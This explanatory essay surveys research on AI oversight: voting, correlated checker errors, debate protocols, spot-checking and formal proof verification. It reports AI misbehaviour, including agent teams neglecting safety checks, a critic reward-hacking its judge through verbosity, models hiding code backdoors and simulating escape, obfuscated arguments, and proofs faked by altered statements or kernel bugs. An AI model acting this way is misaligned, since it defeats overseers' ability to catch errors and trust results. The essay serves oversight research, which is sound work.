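Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to help a language model complete more than a million steps without a mistake. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six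 disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, and gave it only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle.

For each move, their system, called MAKER, collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its mistakes go to a single wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

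p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose the model makes one error per thousand moves. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail within the first several thousand moves. With a required lead of two votes, it would complete the puzzle without an error about 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, about 99.9% of the time. MAKER used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs few extra votes.

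Voting helps only if the model is right more often than wrong on every step. If it is right 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues found steps with unusually high error rates, for no apparent reason, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Mistakes also coincided more often than chance would predict. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but when the researchers tried to repair badly formatted answers, this happened on many more.

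They reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, apparently because the model had become confused and was reasoning in circles. An overseer could likewise ask again when a simple check produces a long or muddled answer.

MAKER had some advantages that an overseer often lacks. Every step had the same form and one correct answer, so the system could count votes by exact comparison. The researchers also supplied the strategy. They describe the experiment as a test of whether a model can execute a plan, and they leave open which important tasks can be split into such small steps.

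### When checkers share blind spots

Voting removes only the mistakes that checkers do not share. Suppose three checkers each miss 2% of faults, as before, but half of the faults each one misses are missed by all three. A majority vote then misses about 1.03% of faults, nearly nine times the 0.12% for independent checkers, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot cannot reduce this below 1%. Repeated votes by one model are especially prone to shared mistakes, because the model gets some questions wrong on every try, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

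Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states this limit in general form. If all the models in a group are wrong on the same share β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to majority votes and to systems that try to send each question to the most suitable model. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, so β was 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. On a set of coding tasks, β was 7.9%. These were whole problems, much harder than a comparison of two entries, so these values of β do not apply to simple checks.

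A designer cannot work out β by comparing the checkers two at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each miss two of four planted faults, and each pair of them has exactly one missed fault in common. The shared fault could be different for each pair, so that no fault gets past all three people, or it could be the same one, which all three miss. The pairwise figures are identical in both cases. For Chen's mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on about 2% of problems, less than half the actual rate. The designer therefore has to plant known faults and count how many get past every checker.

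Models often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models shared a developer. When the researchers used some of the models to grade the others, a grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

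Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

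The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made their errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. However, the right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and those people were divided on some items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

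Designers often try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two checkers accept false claims at rates m₁ and m₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false claim with probability:

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

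Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and as much as 5% of the time if the better checker's errors are all shared. The rate is 2.9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 2.2% if the correlation is 0.26. In a study of 15 models with publicly available weights, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier the order reversed, with 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate checker would usually help more than choosing an unrelated one.

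A second model can still detect errors that the first cannot. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to another, using the probability the second model gave each word. On a test of general knowledge, this measure rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the result suggests that a different model provides a better check on an answer than the original model's own confidence.

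A designer can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each question in two opposite forms. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, the two statements are that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two checkers each accept both, they share an error. But this test catches only contradictions, so it misses the shared error when both checkers reject the true statement and accept the false one.

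### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

Checkers who could catch a fault may not look for it when they work in a team. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but were less aligned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

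In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. In the team version, a project manager split the work into eight modules and assigned each to a different agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was only 1 to 5 points.

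Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on catching sepsis, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. Splitting the work also created an exposure failure, because an agent that looked only at its own module could not see how many patients the whole program missed.

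Adding reviewers did not close the gap, whether each agent was paired with a reviewer, the agents reviewed each other, or the project manager reviewed everything. This was true even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped a little with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements did not make agents test more often, but they seem to have made their decisions more cautious.

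These agents were building a program, not reviewing one, but dividing a review among several checkers carries a similar risk. A designer could reduce it by making one of them responsible for checking the whole. The evidence for the cause is weaker outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams did 3 to 17 points worse than single agents, but differences in testing, noticing and fixing problems consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all versions of Claude.

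## Can a hard judgement be reduced to a few easy ones?

A review can be split into small checks that are each easier than the whole, but someone still has to do them all. A contract with 1,000 clauses takes 1,000 checks. The AI system that wrote the contract has far more information about it than the overseer does. An overseer who could use that information without trusting the system might be able to judge the whole contract by checking a handful of clauses.

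Computer scientists have studied arrangements like this since the 1980s as interactive proofs. A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. In AI oversight, the prover is the AI system and the verifier is its overseer. The proof is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound if any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

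The classical theory covers only fully specified computations, which excludes questions such as "is this clause fair to the tenant?" Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A hard judgement then becomes a computation that puts many questions to the oracle and combines the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model and aims to solve broad classes of problems with few questions to the oracle. But the best-known theorem about what a single prover can prove to a quick verifier does not carry over to computations that consult a black box. The model also assumes that the oracle's answers are correct, so a real reviewer's execution errors must be added to any error rate it gives.

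### Narrowing a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to keep the overseer's task small. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a software change too large for anyone to review quickly. One debater writes the change, and the other, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs another version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

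*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In the paper's method, cross-examination, one debater (Alice) writes out every step of a computation and the other (Bob) names one step that is wrong. Suppose Alice adds up 1,024 receipts and writes down the running total after each one. If her final figure is wrong, at least one line must have a new total that is not the old total plus the receipt. Bob names that line, and the judge checks it by reading three numbers and doing one addition.

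For a computation built from s yes-or-no steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits: log₂(s) to identify which step Bob means, and three for the step's result and its two inputs. A computation with a million steps takes 23 bits. There is little room for improvement, because a judge who reads ℓ bits can be led to at most 2^ℓ different places, so if the answer depends on n pieces of input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits.

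This works only if Bob finds the error. If he names a line where the addition is correct, the judge accepts the wrong total. According to Chen and colleagues, debate has to assume that both systems have a real incentive to oppose each other, that they are equally capable, and that one of them argues for the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that the last assumption holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, in which case Bob misses the mistake too.

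### When every judgement counts

Chen and colleagues wanted to do without the second debater, but they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this is impossible in general. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 clauses are, and the prover says that they are. Any clause the overseer has not judged could be the bad one, and the prover's claims cannot replace a judgement that only the oracle can make. Even judging a random 95% of the clauses would leave a 5% chance of missing a single bad one. Debate avoids this problem because Bob can name the bad clause.

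A single prover can be enough if the answer does not depend on every judgement being correct. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same even when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the question is whether most of 600 studies found a drug effective, and 400 did. Someone would have to misjudge 100 studies, a sixth of the total, to change the result.

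Robustness lets the overseer check a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. The prover has to answer every question, and its conclusion has to follow from those answers. If the conclusion is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be false too, because fewer false answers could not have changed the result. The overseer picks t questions at random, judges them, and compares its judgements with the prover's answers. The chance of missing every false answer is less than (1 − ε)^t. If ε is 5%, 59 questions are the fewest that bring this bound below 5%, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048.

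In general, keeping the risk to 5% takes about 3/ε judgements, regardless of the total number of questions. The overseer needs 59 judgements whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a billion.

| Share of answers that must be false | Judgements needed for a 5% risk | Judgements needed for a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
| 30% | 9 | 39 |

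These figures assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. As with the conference organiser's random draws, even a small error rate could cause frequent false alarms over 59 questions, unless the rule allowed a few mismatches.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption about human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes would overturn does not mean much. They suggest that a designer could make many tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

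Redundancy does not help with the contract, however. If 99 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, changing 50 of the 99,000 answers is enough to flip one clause and with it the whole verdict, so ε is only about 0.05%. Spot-checking would take about 5,900 judgements, whereas reading the contract once takes 1,000. Asking more people forces the prover to tell more lies, but it adds true answers in the same proportion. Robustness suits conclusions that rest on a balance of evidence, but not a search for one decisive fault, such as a backdoor in a program.

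### Rewinding the prover

Spot-checking also requires the prover to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check. Otherwise the prover could answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. The overseer must then confirm that the conclusion follows from the answers, without reading them all.

Chen and colleagues have the prover start by sending a checksum, a short summary that commits the prover to one set of answers. In the versions of their protocol that are secure against any prover, the verifier's work still grows with the size of the computation. Another version requires less work but relies on cryptography, which a powerful enough prover might break.

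*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that an overseer often controls the machine the AI runs on. The AI works out a full record of the computation, including its answer to every question the oracle would get. The overseer then saves the AI's state, asks for one entry in the record, restores the saved state and asks for another. Because the AI has no memory of the earlier requests, it cannot adapt its replies to them, so the replies are as fixed as if it had written down the whole record in advance.

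The record uses an error-correcting code, in which any two different records differ in many places, so checking a few entries is enough to confirm that the record is consistent. The overseer then asks the oracle roughly 1/ε of the questions and compares the answers. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the overseer does not rewind, as an agent with internet access might.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels of an image, and it was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation ran the classifier on many views of one image and reported whether most of the guesses were a particular digit. Guan and colleagues ran it on 50 images, with the number of views ranging from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26).

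The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. At the largest size, that is 840,000 times fewer than the computation itself uses. The chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. So few questions were enough because the results were very robust. A result could be false only if about 31% of the classifier's answers were wrong, and a random sample of 76 would almost always include at least one of those wrong answers.

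This required the prover to do about 60 times the work of running the computation directly. The verifier saved time only above about seven million views, but that figure understates the benefit. Guan and colleagues had stored the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. If a person made the judgements instead, they would be by far the most time-consuming part.

Guan and colleagues point out a more serious limit, which is that the verifier did not need the prover, because it could have learned which way a majority leans by sampling about as many views itself. The same is true of the drug studies. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the answers, such as using earlier ones to choose later questions, but the experiment included no such case. Guan and colleagues also selected images with robust results and drew the views at random, whereas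 an adversary might choose misleading pixels. The experiment confirms that the number of questions need not grow with the task, but nobody has yet shown this for a judgement that an overseer could not have made by sampling alone.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate requires Bob to be able to find the flaw, though it does not require robustness. He can find it with the receipts because Alice has written out every step. But Alice can't always do that when each step has to be simple enough for a person to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of an argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Designers therefore use recursion, in which Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one, Alice splits that one, and so on until they reach a claim a person can judge.

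A dishonest Alice can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose she claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains one. Bob knows she is wrong somewhere, but he can only guess where, and he has to guess again each time she divides an interval. He will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim, and the judge will side with Alice.

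Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It is an exposure failure, because the judge never sees the flawed step. The prime number example is artificial, since the judge could run the same fast test, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Their remedy is prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true, while maintaining that they are not all true. If Alice says that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim turns out true and loses 0.75 when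 it turns out false:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Alice gains nothing on average, so a flaw she cannot find herself no longer helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot profitably dispute, using a limited multiple of her computing effort. In the proof, that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims but more than a billion for ten. Alice can therefore split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

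Bob can also attack a true claim by giving low estimates, so Alice is sure to win with an honest argument only if it is stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small. In the example of the drug studies, ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q, and the method loses its advantage over checking the full argument. Prover-estimator debate therefore struggles with the same kind of judgement as spot-checking. If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right, which is a false alarm rather than a false pass.

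The theory is still changing. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects a definition of stability that had made its main theorem wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a research plan from UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input among the things debate still needs.

### Debate with weaker judges

Most experiments use a looser kind of debate, in which the judge reads free-form arguments and decides who is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The consultant caused many of the human judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

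In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters choose their own positions. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Some judges were far weaker than the models they assessed. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

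The table gives the change in the judge's score, which averages how well it recognised right answers and how well it recognised wrong ones. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
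| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points. In these three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the differences were not statistically significant.

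Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must verify what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, where the judges tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. Because there were only five pairings and the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

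Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases. These gains therefore come from one independent critique that gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails, and not from narrowing a dispute over many rounds, as the theory describes. Rounds of argument may still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

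People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

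Even after a debate, people chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That error rate is far too high for a check that an overseer should almost never get wrong. The debates ended with people choosing between two arguments about an unfamiliar subject, which is harder than looking up a version number.

Weak judges may do better with a format less adversarial than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two expert models work through their disagreement step by step to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. With a second pair of experts, the judge's ability made no significant difference.

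A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Adding a critic raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer. But this worked only when the critic had a limit of 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge tended to reward.

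### When the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They set up four games between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In the first, the Guard judges a debate. In the second, it looks for a backdoor the Houdini has hidden in a program. The third is Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and the fourth is a simulated escape from an AI company.

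Each model received an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role in each game. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. With backdoors, general ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. More capable models more often produced backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them any better.

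From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in general. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates were:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
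|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than a coin toss, though it is far higher than those for the other games. As Engels and colleagues note, a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates also come from models that date from 2025 or earlier and were told to be deceptive, not trained to be. Real steps of oversight might not fail independently of each other. The debates had no final question that the judge could settle by looking something up, so the estimates do not apply to an argument that has narrowed to one easy check.

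## What is left to check when a computer verifies a formal proof?

In a debate, the judge depends on one of the debaters to find the wrong step. A formal proof removes that dependence because its language is precise enough for a computer to check whether each step follows from the ones before it. The overseer doesn't have to follow the argument, which may run to millions of lines, or trust its author, who may be a person or an AI system. They still have to work out what the proof establishes and whether that is what they wanted to know.

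### A small program that checks every step

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, an author can write short commands such as "simplify both sides", and Lean expands them into a full proof in which each step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks each step. If a mistake by an AI model or a bug in the code that expands the commands leads to a step that breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof. To trust the proof, the overseer only needs to trust the kernel.

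An early success was the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof relied on a computer calculation. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of about 60,000 lines that the proof assistant Rocq could check in full.

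Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing formal proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. He also thought that a small checker would make it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted, but in July 2026 researchers found two ways to do so in Lean.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) notes that such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even,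 or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Running a second, independently written checker gives some protection. The checker nanoda did not have the second bug, but it had a different one, and according to Lean, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs would rarely both accept the same accidental mistake, but an adversary who knows of both bugs can write a proof that exploits them together. Once a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck existing proofs with the corrected kernel.

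An AI system can also cheat without exploiting the kernel, by changing the statement or adding an axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's manual recommends a tool, comparator, for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source, including an unaligned AI. Someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file and leaves a gap where the proof should go. According to the tool's description on ecosyste.ms, comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves that statement, uses only axioms on an approved list and passes the kernel. It relies on the kernel being correct, so the second July bug worked against it too.

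These checks are all mechanical, but someone has to run them. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells readers to confirm that the code compiles and that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since Lean doesn't check a file it never compiles. Compiling a large proof can require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an example. Anthropic asked the blogger to look at the 13 million lines of code in its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

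### Does the theorem match the claim?

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, a person still has to check four things:

- the statement matches the claim that people care about
- the definitions in the statement have their intended meaning
- the assumptions can actually hold
- any formal description of a program, machine or event matches the real one.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a short example of how a formal statement can go wrong. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of three or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

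That mistake could not lead to a false pass, because the kernel would reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for models that translate mathematics into Lean. A model was given a deliberately wrong step to translate: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since "if P then Q" is true whenever P is impossible, the false step became a theorem that Lean would accept.

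FaithformBench found such silent corrections in every specially trained translation model it tested, and the models best at translating correct statements made them most often. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Another model can help review the translation, but not reliably. In research on program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

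Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code by Xena's count. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. Lean would have helped with three other papers in the release, which had no Lean code and which OpenAI has retracted because of a sign error.

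A theorem's definitions can take far longer to read than its statement. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement takes a few lines, but it relies on an AI-generated library in which Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. As the example with 3ˣ shows, that reasoning doesn't rule out errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

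In early November, a committee of five experts was reviewing OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. They were checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof checker could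 have detected.

The committee's tests suggest a way to simplify the overseer's job. Experts can list properties that the right object must have and ask the AI system to prove each one, instead of deciding whether a long definition is right. The kernel checks each proof, and every proof rules out some wrong definitions. But the experts still have to know which properties to ask for, and leaving one off the list is an exposure failure.

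### Proofs about software

Ordinary software rarely comes with a precise statement of what it should do, and a valid proof of the wrong property doesn't help the overseer. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, someone has to decide whether "works" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled user can't block the others. They also have to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

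The standard example of thorough formal verification is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof shows that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years and about 23 lines for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic produced the proofs with a partner called Theorem, using Claude to write them. They cover much more code than seL4's proofs but establish much less about that code.

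| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs establish | The code does exactly what its specification requires | Test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Inputs covered | All | Those under 64 megabytes |
| Code covered | 8,700 lines of C | 239 test entry points, in compiled form |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |

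EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantee applies only to specified entry points in a modelled computer and operating system. A library that silently dropped half of a document would still satisfy it, unless one of the tests contained an assertion about the missing half.

The narrow property made the specifications much easier to obtain. The libraries already had fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted these tests into specifications automatically, and Claude then proved that the libraries don't crash on any input up to the size limit. In the process, Claude found and fixed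 hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. An overseer who wants to know what the proofs cover can start from the existing tests instead of a new specification for each library.

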